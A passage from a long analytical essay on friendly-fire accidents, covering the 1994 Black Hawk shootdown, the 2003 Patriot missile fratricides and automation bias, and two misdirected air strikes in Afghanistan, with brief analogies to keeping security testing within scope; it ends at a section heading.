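Most of these checks depended on the belief that no friendly helicopters were there. That belief came from the schedule and the entry rule, and it affected how the pilots interpreted everything afterwards, so a one-second friendly reply could seem like a fault and a fuel tank like a weapon. The controllers had a related belief, that the Black Hawks had landed or were still near the border. Checks that share an assumption tend to fail together, so counting them overestimates the protection they provide.

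People also drew conclusions from one another's silence. The AWACS crew did not mention friendly helicopters, which gave the pilots another reason to think there were none. The command officer waited for the pilots to consult him, while the investigators thought the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. The helicopter crews relied on the AWACS to tell other aircraft where they were. Each expectation was reasonable in theory, but together they left nobody responsible for asking whether the contacts might be the Black Hawks.

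The missing IFF replies are a partial exception. A transponder's reply does not depend on what a pilot believes, so a separate cause, perhaps the terrain, must have contributed. But better-informed pilots would have had much less reason to treat the lack of a reply as suspicious.

### Investigations and punishments

An Air Force board led by Major General James Andrus heard 137 witnesses and reported after 42 days. Andrus attributed the shootdown to a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from headquarters and ended with the two pilots' errors. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. Defense Secretary William Perry called it "a tragedy that never should have happened" and approved removing a general and another officer from their posts, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

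GAO interviewed more than 160 people and judged the board's work extensive but incomplete. Besides misjudging the Mode 1 failure, the board left out the pilots' duty to report to the command officer. It also repeated a former commander's claim that this officer had no power to make decisions, although better-placed witnesses contradicted him. The board did not discuss discipline among the F-15 pilots, which officials told GAO was a known problem. GAO thought this information could have influenced the punishments, but not the board's conclusion about the cause. It also said nobody could be sure a call to the command officer would have changed the outcome.

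The military justice system investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director, Captain Jim Wang, went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. Another officer received a reprimand as non-judicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action. The Air Force dropped charges of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty against May, and both pilots received letters of reprimand.

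In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff found that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. He barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least as long. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the cases, but the Pentagon would not let it interview the officers who had decided them.

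### Practical drift and missing control

The shootdown attracted researchers who study organisations because it involved so many mistakes and no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes it to "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Snook was an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour and had been a victim of friendly fire.

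The AWACS crews' treatment of helicopters fits this explanation well. Keeping a helicopter with the en route controller saved work and did no harm while flights stayed near the border. The Black Hawk pilots used one IFF code everywhere, which also caused no visible trouble. Such habits become dangerous when groups that rarely deal with each other must suddenly coordinate, because each still expects the other to follow the written rules. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, so the people in it had little reason to suspect a problem.

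Snook concludes that people behaved as theory would predict and calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some complex systems are bound to produce accidents.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Her method identifies who controls whom, from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and what each level must prevent or ensure. The pilots, for example, had to know the status of every aircraft in the zone. The analyst then asks why each level failed to meet its requirements, looking for wrong beliefs about the situation, missing feedback, poor coordination and delays.

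Applying this method to the shootdown leads to the top of the operation. The Army helicopters and Air Force jets had separate chains of command that met only at Pilkington's level. After its mission changed in 1991, the operation had abolished the post responsible for coordinating them and had not created another channel. Pilkington's evidence that coordination worked came from the F-16 briefings and his own trips as a helicopter passenger, when the AWACS seemed to be following the flight properly.

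Both accounts include local adaptation, but they disagree about particular failures. Snook attributes the missed handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues answer that en route controllers normally kept responsibility for the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Their objection is convincing about the formal handover, though they concede that controllers sitting together might have mentioned the flight informally.

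Snook also attributes the pilots' speed to the defensive reactions that fighter training makes automatic, and to how rarely pilots get a chance at combat in peacetime. Leveson and colleagues consider any such explanation uncertain because the pilots' accounts changed between the first day and the official inquiry, when they faced possible prosecution.

The failure to report to the command officer is harder to explain by practical drift. The board's legal adviser thought such reports "may not have been common practice", which would fit a slow change of habit. But a commander had restated the rule only a week before, after F-15 pilots had openly resisted it. If Wickson and May knew that, they were disregarding a recent order. The officials who stressed indiscipline had their own reasons to blame the pilots, so the evidence does not settle whether the cause was drift or indiscipline.

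The larger disagreement is about how to prevent accidents. Leveson and Dulac (2009) contrast sociological theories of accidents, including Perrow's, with an engineering approach, in which managers should expect people to adapt procedures and should check whether the results are still safe. One weakness of this approach is that an analyst who looks for a missing control at every level after an accident will usually find one, and the list does not show which mattered most. But some of the gaps in this case were easy to find before the shootdown. If Pilkington's staff had compared the schedules that the F-15 and F-16 squadrons received, they would have seen that only one schedule included the helicopters' flight times.

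## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks in 1994 judged for themselves what they were looking at, whereas in a Patriot air-defence battery a computer classifies each object first and the crew decides whether to accept the result. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot radar.

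### From a radar echo to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, all of them mobile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the radar tracks an object while computers calculate its height, speed and path. The software uses these figures to distinguish aircraft from missiles, identify the type of missile and predict where it will land. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software also counts the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply as evidence that an object is an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

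The crew sees the result as an icon on a digital map, marking the track as friend, foe or unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), the television reporter Robert Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battalion during the invasion, describes two soldiers sitting side by side in the control station. The assistant on the left uses a joystick to select, or "hook", a target and start identifying it, while the officer on the right is in charge. Either can press a tab to open a page of figures showing whether the object is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The icon shows only the system's conclusion, and a crew can fire without looking at the measurements behind it.

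John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Semi-automatic mode is the closest Patriot comes to manual control, but the computer still tracks and classifies targets.

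The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for people to control each one. Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

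In 2003 the Patriot batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. Crews therefore had little reason to shoot at anything they recognised as an aircraft. Both fatal errors began when a computer labelled a jet, or something near it, as a missile.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence puts the shootdown at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both reported dates are correct.

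The jet had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The object was classified as a missile partly because of the lack of an IFF reply. The missing reply therefore did not independently confirm the missile icon, although it might have seemed to.

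The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The Board thought a crew with a wider view of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. The isolation may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working.

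Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board gives about one minute to decide whether to engage, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Hawley may have been measuring a shorter interval, such as the time left after the classification appeared, but he does not explain the difference. Both investigations had good access to evidence, since the British board saw American witness statements and Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries.

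The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing and the software would have reclassified it. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not Iraq's particular threats or how to spot a false alarm. The crew themselves decided to fire, and the self-defence rules allowed it.

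In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), a master's thesis supervised by Nancy Leveson, Scott McCarthy sets out the two crews' actions side by side. The Tornado's crew checked that their IFF switches were set correctly and began their descent. At about the same point in the timeline, the Patriot system classified their aircraft as a missile. Both crews had followed their procedures, but neither could see the information that mattered most to the other.

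### British and American accounts of the silent transponder

The two governments published their conclusions on the same day in May 2004 but emphasized different causes. US Central Command said that a transponder failure had caused the Patriot system to misidentify the jet, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause and that the IFF failure was one of several contributory factors.

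The Tornado's Mode 4 IFF had passed a ground check before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the RAF investigators found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during its mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. They also concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose, although Riggs reports that one Patriot battery was first told that the dead crew were to blame.

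A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, so the American account is correct but incomplete. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile might also have prevented it. The British account seems more useful for preventing future shootdowns, because transponders will sometimes fail.

It also found fault with the British side. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. There was a procedure for IFF failure, but a crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

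The Board's conclusion that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely is less certain, because it assumes the Tornado could still have answered in Mode 1. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, loading the codes would not have helped.

### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Fox News, a Central Command spokesman said the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

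In this case the pilot misidentified the target. The Air Force said he did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot, according to Trench Art's article, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew only that a ground-based missile radar was tracking him, and that he was right to fire. A radar lock is good evidence of danger, but it doesn't necessarily show whose radar it is.

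Much less is known about the battery. The Los Angeles Times reported that it had locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, reported instead that the crew had left the system on automatic while they sheltered from mortar fire, and that the software had apparently received the F-16's IFF reply and identified the jet as friendly. If so, IFF protected the jet while nobody was at the battery's controls. But this version is poorly supported. It is also uncertain how the battery had classified the F-16, what links it had to headquarters and how long the pilot had to decide.

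Other aircrews' experiences help explain the pilot's decision. Lambeth found that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, several released chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called an AWACS radar plane to get the battery to break off. One F-16 pilot said of the damaged radar, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." False alarms by Patriot batteries were making pilots readier to treat a radar lock as an attack, and so more likely to misidentify a friendly radar.

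### The F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles hit his F/A-18 near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home, and that more than 1,000 aircraft used the airspace every day. Official accounts date his death to 2 April, but *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, a user-contributed Aviation Safety Network record, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April. Both could be right if the official date uses Greenwich time, as the date of the Tornado shootdown does.

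Commanders had already tried to prevent a repeat of the Tornado shootdown by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The rest of the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. This was meant to give people a second look at a target before anyone made the launchers ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what followed. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central, which also designated the jet as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and judged that the missile was heading towards it and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

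The Post reports that the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's 2017 account, however, the tactical director at the command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Riggs's sources also describe an order to prepare the launchers that set off an automatic launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits the version from Hawley and Riggs's sources better than the Post's. If Hawley is right, nobody made a separate decision to fire, because under the standby rule the order to ready the launchers also served as the final authorisation.

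There may have been no missile-like object on the jet's path. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. An Army history of the war also listed interference as a possible factor in the loss of a US fighter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. MIT physicist Theodore Postol's slides, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggest how this could happen.

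A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If the echo returns after time *t*, the target is at distance *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, because the pulse travels there and back. When a second Patriot radar illuminates the same aircraft, its pulse can also bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar slightly after that radar's own echo. If the first radar mistakes that pulse for its own echo, it shows a second target farther away in the same direction. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond adds 15 kilometres. Because the beam points upwards, the false target also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol calculated that, for some aircraft heights and distances between radars, the false target's apparent height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

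This explanation is a guess, as the paper's title says. The evidence for interference in general is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. If Postol was right, agreement between neighbouring batteries was poor evidence of a real missile, because the batteries' own radars were producing the false tracks.

If the track was false, the state of White's transponder, which is uncertain, might not have mattered. His aircraft was many kilometres from the apparent target, so a reply from it would not have cleared that target. The missile could still have hit him, because the battery fired PAC-3s, which use their own radar for the final approach and destroy a target by colliding with it. Hawley thinks that the missile searched for a target that was not there and found the F/A-18 instead. As with the range gate on the Vincennes, the crew's display did not match the aircraft they were engaging,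 but in Hawley's account the missile itself made the final switch.

Unlike the battery that shot down the Tornado, the second battery was in contact with its command post. The mistake spread through that contact, which could have helped only if someone had supplied evidence that did not come from Patriot radars, such as White's flight plan or an AWACS track.

### Warnings before the shootdown

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also picked up false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training system could not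 reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise recognising them.

Riggs had left the battery before White died and relied on unnamed Army sources for what happened. They said the icon looked much more credible than earlier false tracks because several batteries were following it, it had a launch point in Iraq, and its predicted impact point was the battery itself. The missiles launched before anyone could open the page that showed the target's speed.

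Officers at another battery, about 100 miles farther south, then saw the symbol for White's wingman change from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on their screen. They had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman survived. They could wait because they were farther from the apparent danger. This near miss is the best available evidence that the flight data could reveal the error. The data might not have done so for the track that led to White's death, because in Postol's theory a false target can have a missile's speed.

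The accounts are hard to check because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. An Army board later found that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered that unfair hindsight. Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

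The fullest public review of Patriot's performance is by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The full report is classified, but the published summary identifies three shortfalls.

Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports Coyle's explanation that the Pentagon did not consider IFF an important purchase the way it did expensive, highly visible weapons.

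The Board also found that Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships shared and matched their tracks less well than people had assumed. The links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", so a battery could be "very much alone".

The Board also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Crews followed a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war they engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, which the Board summarised as more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to cause a shootdown.

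The ratio matters because even a low error rate can make a large share of missile warnings false. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would still have produced about four false warnings, so almost a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew the software was right about 99.99 percent of friendly flights could easily think a warning was far more reliable than it was. The Board's ratio leaves out Iraqi missiles that Patriot did not engage, but the Army counted only 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in all, so there were still nearly 1,800 friendly flights for each missile.

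It was also well known that any aircraft in the sky was almost certainly American or British, since, as Coyle pointed out, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. This was more useful than any single IFF reply, but it could help only once a crew considered that the "missile" might be an aircraft.

### How much did crews trust the software?

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how Patriot crews had got into this position. He complained of their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley led the review, and his team read inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train. Two of the American batteries' 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, were fratricides, though a rate based on so few events is imprecise.

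Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Patriot's designers had automated one function after another without working out what was left for the crew or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed these faults nor taught crews about them. It assumed that operators would catch the errors, and never tested that assumption. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its units adopted the principle of "trusting the system without question".

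Training reinforced that trust. The Army judged crews ready once they could perform practised routines well, but they got little practice with ambiguous cases. The Army also tended to give key posts to inexperienced people. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to stop monitoring it and accept what it recommends. Test records that documented the misclassifications support him, as do the findings of the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Hawley had also warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. By his account, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The early warning makes it harder to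 dismiss his view as hindsight, but it also means that he had a long-standing position to defend.

The review did not measure how much operators trusted the display when they fired. It shows that the conditions for over-trust existed, but not that a more sceptical crew would have acted differently with the same information and time. In the Tornado case, a sceptical crew could have questioned the missile icon or waited for the flight path to change. But the actual crew had no direct link to headquarters, and their display showed a missile heading straight for them.

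Over-trust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The standby rule existed because commanders had stopped trusting the system completely. Soldiers in the battalion that Riggs followed had doubts too, and one wondered whether even the first genuine Iraqi missile was real. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the same battery lost contact with the command post and then saw 15 ballistic missiles at once on its screen. It had authority to fire but held back, and the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. On the night of the shootdown, the crew may still have trusted the icon too much because it looked more convincing than the false tracks they had learned to doubt. But the tactical director's main error seems to have been misunderstanding what his order would do, which training people to question a classification would not necessarily have prevented.

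Outside critics gave more weight to the technology. Coyle blamed the software, and Postol suspected radar interference and the missiles' homing systems, which had steered them well away from the targets the crews thought they were shooting at. Raytheon emphasised combat identification and awareness of the air picture, which it described as problems beyond Patriot. These explanations can all be partly true, because the system can misclassify an aircraft and the operator may then be unable to question the classification or fail to do so.

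### The case for firing early

Patriot crews had good reasons to fear waiting to fire. Intelligence briefings had warned of chemical warheads, and Riggs's battalion expected heavy attacks around Karbala. The risk of contamination was a reason to intercept missiles at high altitude, which required launching early. The F-16 incident showed that an anti-radiation missile could disable a battery's radar. If the track that turned out to be a Tornado had been a missile, a battery that hesitated could have lost its radar, leaving the soldiers it protected without missile defence.

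The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas assigned to them. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the Board considered the ninth probable. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counted all nine as destroyed.

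Sceptics had reason to ask for the data, because in 1991 the Army first said that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scud missiles, and a congressional investigation later found good evidence for four at most. The Board's verdict on 2003 is more credible, since it drew on other sensors and did not count the doubtful case as certain. But it covers only the missiles that Patriot engaged. The Army's war history recorded 14 others, of which four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. It did not explain the remaining nine, although it implied that at least three were not heading for anything important. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles.

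These successes do not justify the two fratricides, because the same crews might have stopped the same missiles with stricter checks on doubtful tracks. Critics and defenders of Patriot disagreed about how much delay such checks would add. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could have more say in the decision without adding much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives, and he worried about changes that would slow military operations. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what a crew can learn in a few extra seconds. The RAF inquiry thought a delay would probably have corrected the Tornado's classification. If the track had been a real missile, the same delay would have left less time to stop it.

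### Changes after the shootdowns

The quickest changes concerned authority to fire. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' permission to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so the approval rule practically removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles needed intercepting, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches.

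Commanders also told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable than Mode 4 but easier for an enemy to imitate. This trade-off was reasonable because Iraq had no aircraft in the air. The RAF officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also asked for the Tornado to be modified so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. These measures addressed the fault better than a reminder to switch on the transponder would have, since the Tornado's crew had checked their switches. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Mode 5 later replaced Mode 4.

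To make batteries less isolated, the Army added satellite radio at the battalion command post, giving it voice and data contact with the higher headquarters responsible for identification and engagement. It also changed the software that classified tracks and matched them between sensors. A larger proposal was to move the decision to fire from the battery to a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the control room of an Aegis cruiser. Its supporters thought two people in a van could no longer do the job. But the Vincennes had such a control room when it shot down an airliner, so more people and screens could not be enough by themselves.

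Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to query the system about a classification. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was perhaps to accept that Patriot can be wrong. But he found that courses were not much longer, that most of the new material had been added onto the old curriculum, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

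### Results in later tests

According to Riggs's sources, false missile tracks kept appearing in exercises at Fort Bliss after the war. The main test of the changes involved a major software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, and the new coordination centre. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and then observed the test. Fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were conditions that could lead to them, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched incorrectly.

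This is evidence that the changes as a whole had not solved the problem, but it does not show which part had failed. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the intended level of performance, so a poor result could have come from the software, the crews or both, as Hawley acknowledges. Test planners also rewrote some events to make up for the crews' weaknesses, which probably made the test easier than combat. The Army's evaluators concluded that the update demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided.

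The request to release the software nevertheless described the system as working well and mostly left out these findings. Hawley attributes this partly to how the Army handles test results. Equipment programme managers must produce a plan to correct hardware or software faults before release, but nobody had to do this for training faults. He wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 were still occurring in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

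## Two misdirected air strikes in Afghanistan, 2001 and 2014

In two American air strikes in Afghanistan, the bombs landed where people had sent them, unlike the missile in the F/A-18 shootdown, which, if Hawley is right, hit an aircraft that nobody had aimed it at. In 2001 a controller apparently sent a bomber his own coordinates. In 2014 a bomber crew looked for the lights that marked friendly soldiers, using a sensor that could not detect those lights.

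Both strikes were close air support, in which aircraft attack an enemy near friendly troops. The aircrew often cannot tell the two sides apart, so a controller on the ground tells them where the target and the friendly troops are.

### A battery change near Kandahar

On the morning of 5 December 2001, US Army Special Forces soldiers and Afghan fighters held a hill at Showali Kowt, a village north of Kandahar. They were escorting Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader later that day. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel David Fox, described the strike to the PBS programme *Frontline*. The troops had noticed a cave 2.5 to 3 kilometres to the south, and Navy jets had hit its entrance with two laser-guided bombs, to little effect. Air Force controllers on the hill then called in a B-52 bomber, which dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb. This type of bomb flies to whatever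 coordinates it receives, and it hit Fox's position.

*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) gives the usual explanation. The controller was using a satellite navigation receiver that could also calculate the position of a distant target. He had already worked out a Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result, and then the battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own coordinates. He did not know it did this, and he passed those coordinates to the bomber.

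The error would have been hard for the observer to notice from the coordinates. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so the latitude of a cave three kilometres to the south differs from his own by less than three hundredths of a degree. The change of format made the error even harder to notice, because he would have had to divide the minutes by 60 and the seconds by 3,600 to compare the new figures with those he had given the jet. Soldiers carry the device mainly to find out where they are, so showing its own position is a sensible default, but it caused trouble here because the same screen displayed targets in the same form.

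This account is plausible but thinly sourced. Loeb relied on one unnamed senior defence official. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives the same cause and cites unnamed defence officials, who may include Loeb's source. US Central Command, which ran the war, declined to comment to Loeb because it had not finished reviewing the investigation. Its commander, General Tommy Franks, told Frontline that he suspected bad coordinates but was not sure. He thought the error could have been made on the ground or aboard the aircraft.

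At the end of March 2002 the Pentagon released some of its findings on ten incidents in Afghanistan, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New friendly fire concerns raised*. *US 'not to blame' for Afghan casualties* (Buncombe, 2002) reported that Franks attributed the friendly-fire deaths to procedural or communications errors, a description that fits a forgotten default but also many other mistakes. The evidence for wrong coordinates is better than the evidence for the battery explanation. A bomb with faulty guidance could have landed anywhere, and would have hit the group that called for it only by a remarkable coincidence.

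The strike killed three American soldiers and wounded about 20. Flying glass cut Karzai's face. The number of Afghan dead is uncertain. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* gave five, while the Los Angeles Times later reported about 25, citing Karzai's brother and one of his bodyguards. A Central Command spokesman did not dispute the higher figure and said, "We do not have good numbers."

The official Loeb quoted called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and wanted soldiers to know their equipment better. Training would help, but a tired controller under fire would still have to remember that an ordinary-looking set of coordinates might be his own.

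### Defaults and stale values

A default value is one a system fills in when nobody has chosen one. A stale value was once correct but now refers to something else, or to nothing. On the Vincennes, the airliner's old track number became stale when it was reassigned to a Navy jet. Either kind of value can look like a valid target, so checking its format will not reveal the error. Reading the coordinates back would not have revealed it either, because that would only have confirmed that the B-52 crew had heard the wrong position as it was given.

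The same thing can happen on a network. Suppose a company rents a server from a cloud provider and lists the server's internet address in the scope of a security test. The company then gives up the server, and the provider assigns the address to another customer. A tester who connects a week later gets a normal response from an address that is still in scope, but has reached the other customer's machine.

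### Six soldiers on a ridge

The second strike is much better documented, thanks to U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014). On 9 June 2014, American and Afghan troops spent the day clearing a valley in Zabul province before an election, then prepared to leave by helicopter. A B-1 bomber arrived at about 19:15 to protect them and circled five miles out. The controller gave its crew the positions of three friendly groups.

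At 19:49 one of these groups, on low ground, reported enemy fire. Its leader, Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald, sent some soldiers up a ridge about 140 metres to the north-west. One man's radio battery was dead, so McDonald called him back, and another man's transmit switch was broken. McDonald sent up a third soldier to keep them in contact. The controller was with the ground commander, more than a kilometre away. Word of the move went out over the team's radio, but the people directing the strike did not effectively share it.

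The soldiers on the ridge started shooting at suspected enemy positions, and the bomber crew saw their muzzle flashes. The controller told the crew that only friendly troops had infrared strobes, small flashing lights invisible to the naked eye, so anyone there without one was an enemy. He asked whether any strobes were visible, and the officer operating the bomber's sensor replied, "negative IR strobes".

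### A sensor that could not see the strobes

At least one strobe on the ridge was working. Staff Sergeant Scott Studenmund wore it on his helmet, and several soldiers below saw it after he climbed up.

The bomber's Sniper targeting pod detected infrared wavelengths of 3.3 to 5.0 microns, while the soldiers' strobes emitted light at 0.81 to 0.91 microns. Both are infrared, but the pod detects heat, including the hot gas of a muzzle flash, and the strobes emit light just beyond visible red, which night-vision goggles can detect. Through the pod, the crew could therefore see the soldiers' gunfire but not the strobes that marked them as friendly. One of the pilots also used night-vision goggles, but these could detect the strobes only up to about 7,000 metres away, and the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres from the troops.

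A missing signal is evidence only if the observer would probably have seen it had it been there. Suppose the pod could detect 95 percent of strobes. It would then miss a friendly strobe 5 percent of the time, so the crew would be 20 times as likely to see no strobe if the people on the ridge were enemies without strobes. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy, but with the actual pod, the ridge would have looked the same whoever was there. The ratio was therefore one, and the crew's answer should not have changed anyone's mind.

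The crew could have discovered from what they had already seen that their sensor could not detect strobes. Minutes earlier, they had identified muzzle flashes at the known friendly position in the valley. Every member of the Special Forces team had a strobe, so if any strobes at that position were on, a sensor that could detect them should have shown them. Nobody seems to have asked why the crew saw none.

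Central Command found a "pervasive belief" among aircrews, controllers and ground units that the bomber's pod could detect strobes, and nothing in the relevant manuals contradicted this. Three minutes after the bombs hit, the controller asked whether the pod could detect strobes, and the crew said yes. Twelve days after the strike, while the investigation was still under way, all aircrew were sent a notice about identifying friendly troops.

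A network scan can miss a warning in the same way. An organisation might put a notice on its login page saying that the system is in live use and that outsiders must not test it. A basic port scan records which services a machine offers but never opens the page, so its results contain no warning whether or not the notice exists. A tester who treats the absence of a warning as permission repeats the mistake about the strobes.

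### Twenty minutes before the bombs fell

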